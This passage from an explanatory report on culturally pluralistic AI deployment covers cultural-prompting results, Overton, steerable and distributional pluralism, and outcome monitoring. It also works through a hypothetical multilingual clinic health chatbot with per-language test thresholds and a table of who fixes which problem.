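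The gains were largest on religion and smaller or absent on trust in institutions and democracy. Jordan, India and China improved much more than Britain, Canada and the United States. Locally developed models did not reliably do better. A Hindi model roughly matched Claude on India but did worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while an Arabic model's forecasts moved away from the survey answers. At least two of the three local models were small, so a larger one might do better.

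Cultural prompting seems more useful for forecasting a national survey than for advising a person. Someone who mentions being from Jordan may not want the average Jordanian's opinions. It is better to ask users about the fact that affects the answer, such as whether a patient plans to fast, then show them what the system has recorded and let them correct it. Some people will skip the question, and the answers may be sensitive data that the deployer has to protect.

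### Three ways to serve several value systems

Even a system that knows its user's circumstances will get questions that people disagree about. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) sets out three aims for such cases. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate these aims with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented figures, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

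A model that shows a range of views would describe all three positions. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of acceptable opinion. The main risk is that a longer list can look fairer while including views that hardly anyone holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore use two scores. If people support five positions and a model lists eight, including four of those five, its coverage is 4/5, or 0.8, but its validity is only 4/8, or 0.5. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, which *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* acknowledges is difficult. Questions of fact, such as the safe dose of a medicine, don't need a range of opinions.

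The second aim, steerable pluralism, is for the model to adapt its answers to a user or group. A model asked to give priority to people with limited mobility would answer the street question from their standpoint. This works well when users choose the standpoint, but becomes stereotyping when the system infers it from their nationality. If 60% of people from a country want relatives involved in medical decisions, a chatbot that assumes this about all of them will be wrong about the other 40%. Testers should include questions that different groups answer in much the same way, to check whether the model makes up cultural differences.

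Distributional pluralism aims to match a population's spread of views. Over many runs, the model would favour broad expansion 50% of the time, exemptions 30% and no change 20%. This is useful for simulating a survey but odd for giving advice, because each user would get one answer more or less at random. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that somebody must choose the population, that existing inequalities affect the views a survey records, and that those views change over time.

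A good overall match can also hide serious errors. In another example from Wu and Bodhwani, one of two equal-sized groups chooses an option 80% of the time and the other chooses it 20% of the time. A model that reverses the groups still gets the overall figure of 50% right. Models can match well overall and still miss small minorities. If people choose three answers in shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, a model that gives 70%, 30% and 0% misplaces only a tenth of the total but leaves out everyone who chose the third answer.

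For most advice, systems should state facts as facts, present a range of views on contested matters, and adapt to users' stated preferences.

### Monitor outcomes and be willing not to deploy

Google corrected its warnings about nationalities only after public complaints. A deployer can do better by regularly reviewing a sample of conversations in every language and giving users an easy way to report a bad answer. Redress requires a named person with the authority to correct the error and deal with its consequences. It also requires vendors and deployers to share records, as the Workday case shows.

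Monitoring works least well for small groups. If 40 people a month use a chatbot in one language and each has a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 13% chance that nobody will get one in a given month. A month without harmful answers is therefore weak evidence of safety, and staff may have to review every conversation in that language.

A team should also decide before testing what result would stop the launch, because it will be tempted to lower the standard later. Tantalaki and colleagues list restricting deployment as one possible response to severe harms that a team can't reduce to an acceptable level. Restricting deployment can deprive people of a useful service, so the team should compare the system with the help they would otherwise get, which may be an interpreter, a long wait or nothing.

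### An illustration: a health chatbot for a multilingual district

A hypothetical clinic serves a district where people speak five languages, and its nurses spend hours each day answering similar questions by phone. The manager wants a chatbot, and a software company offers to build one on a large provider's model.

The clinic first limits the task to questions about appointments, vaccines and diabetes medicines, and rules out diagnosis. It lists the people affected, including nurses, patients without smartphones and relatives who translate. In a session based on ECHO, patients point out that many older people will ask a grandchild to type for them. This would leave them little privacy for questions about sexual health, so the clinic keeps those on the telephone line.

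The clinic holds this session before signing a contract, which allows a second change. Several patients say they change how they take their tablets during Ramadan without telling anyone, and the clinic's leaflets don't mention fasting. A pharmacist writes new guidance, and translators put it into all five languages. The software company had planned to guess patients' religion from their names, but the chatbot will instead ask anyone with a question about diabetes tablets whether they plan to fast. Patients will be able to change their answer.

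The clinic requires at least 95% of the chatbot's answers in each language to be safe and complete, with no missed emergencies. Clinicians write 100 test questions based on real calls, including some with spelling mistakes and some that mix two languages. The chatbot passes in four languages. In the fifth, it scores 71% and twice fails to recognise signs of dangerously low blood sugar. After the software company makes the chatbot draw its answers from the approved leaflets, its score in that language rises to 84%.

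The clinic launches in four languages and keeps a telephone interpreter for the fifth. This could leave speakers of the fifth language with a worse service than everyone else, so the clinic uses some of the time nurses save to shorten those patients' wait.

Two months later, a review finds that speakers of one of the four languages hardly ever reach a nurse through the chatbot. The answers are good, but the button for calling a nurse is still in English, which retraining the model would not have fixed. The software company translates the button that afternoon.

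The table shows who can act on each problem.

| Problem | Model provider | Software company | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answers in the fifth language | Improve training and testing in that language | Draw answers from approved leaflets | Delay the launch and provide an interpreter |
| Advice that ignores fasting | Reduce assumptions based on names | Ask the patient and allow corrections | Write the medical guidance |
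| Few calls to nurses in one language | – | Translate the button | Review calls by language |
| A harmful answer | Correct the fault for all customers | Keep a record of the model version and sources | Contact the patient and arrange care |

A patient might also ask whether to tell their family about a diagnosis. The chatbot can describe several ways people handle this, without assuming which one the patient's community prefers, and offer a conversation with a nurse. If the same patient asks how many tablets to take, the chatbot should give only the approved dose.

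### Is the advice too vague to build from?

Engineers sometimes object, fairly in some cases, that sociotechnical advice tells them to consider context but not what to build. For example, the first step in *Measuring the Machine* is to set out one's worldview, and a team could spend hours on that without changing any code.

The advice becomes specific when each principle produces something that an engineer can build or measure and that can fail a check. In the example, the principles produce a list of excluded topics, 100 test questions, a pass mark for each language, a setting that patients can correct, and a monthly count of calls to nurses.

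No framework can determine whether the clinic's pass mark should be 95% or 90%. The choice depends on how serious the errors are and how good the telephone line is, and reasonable people will disagree about it. Model developers make similar judgements, usually without asking patients, when they choose a benchmark and decide what score is good enough for release.
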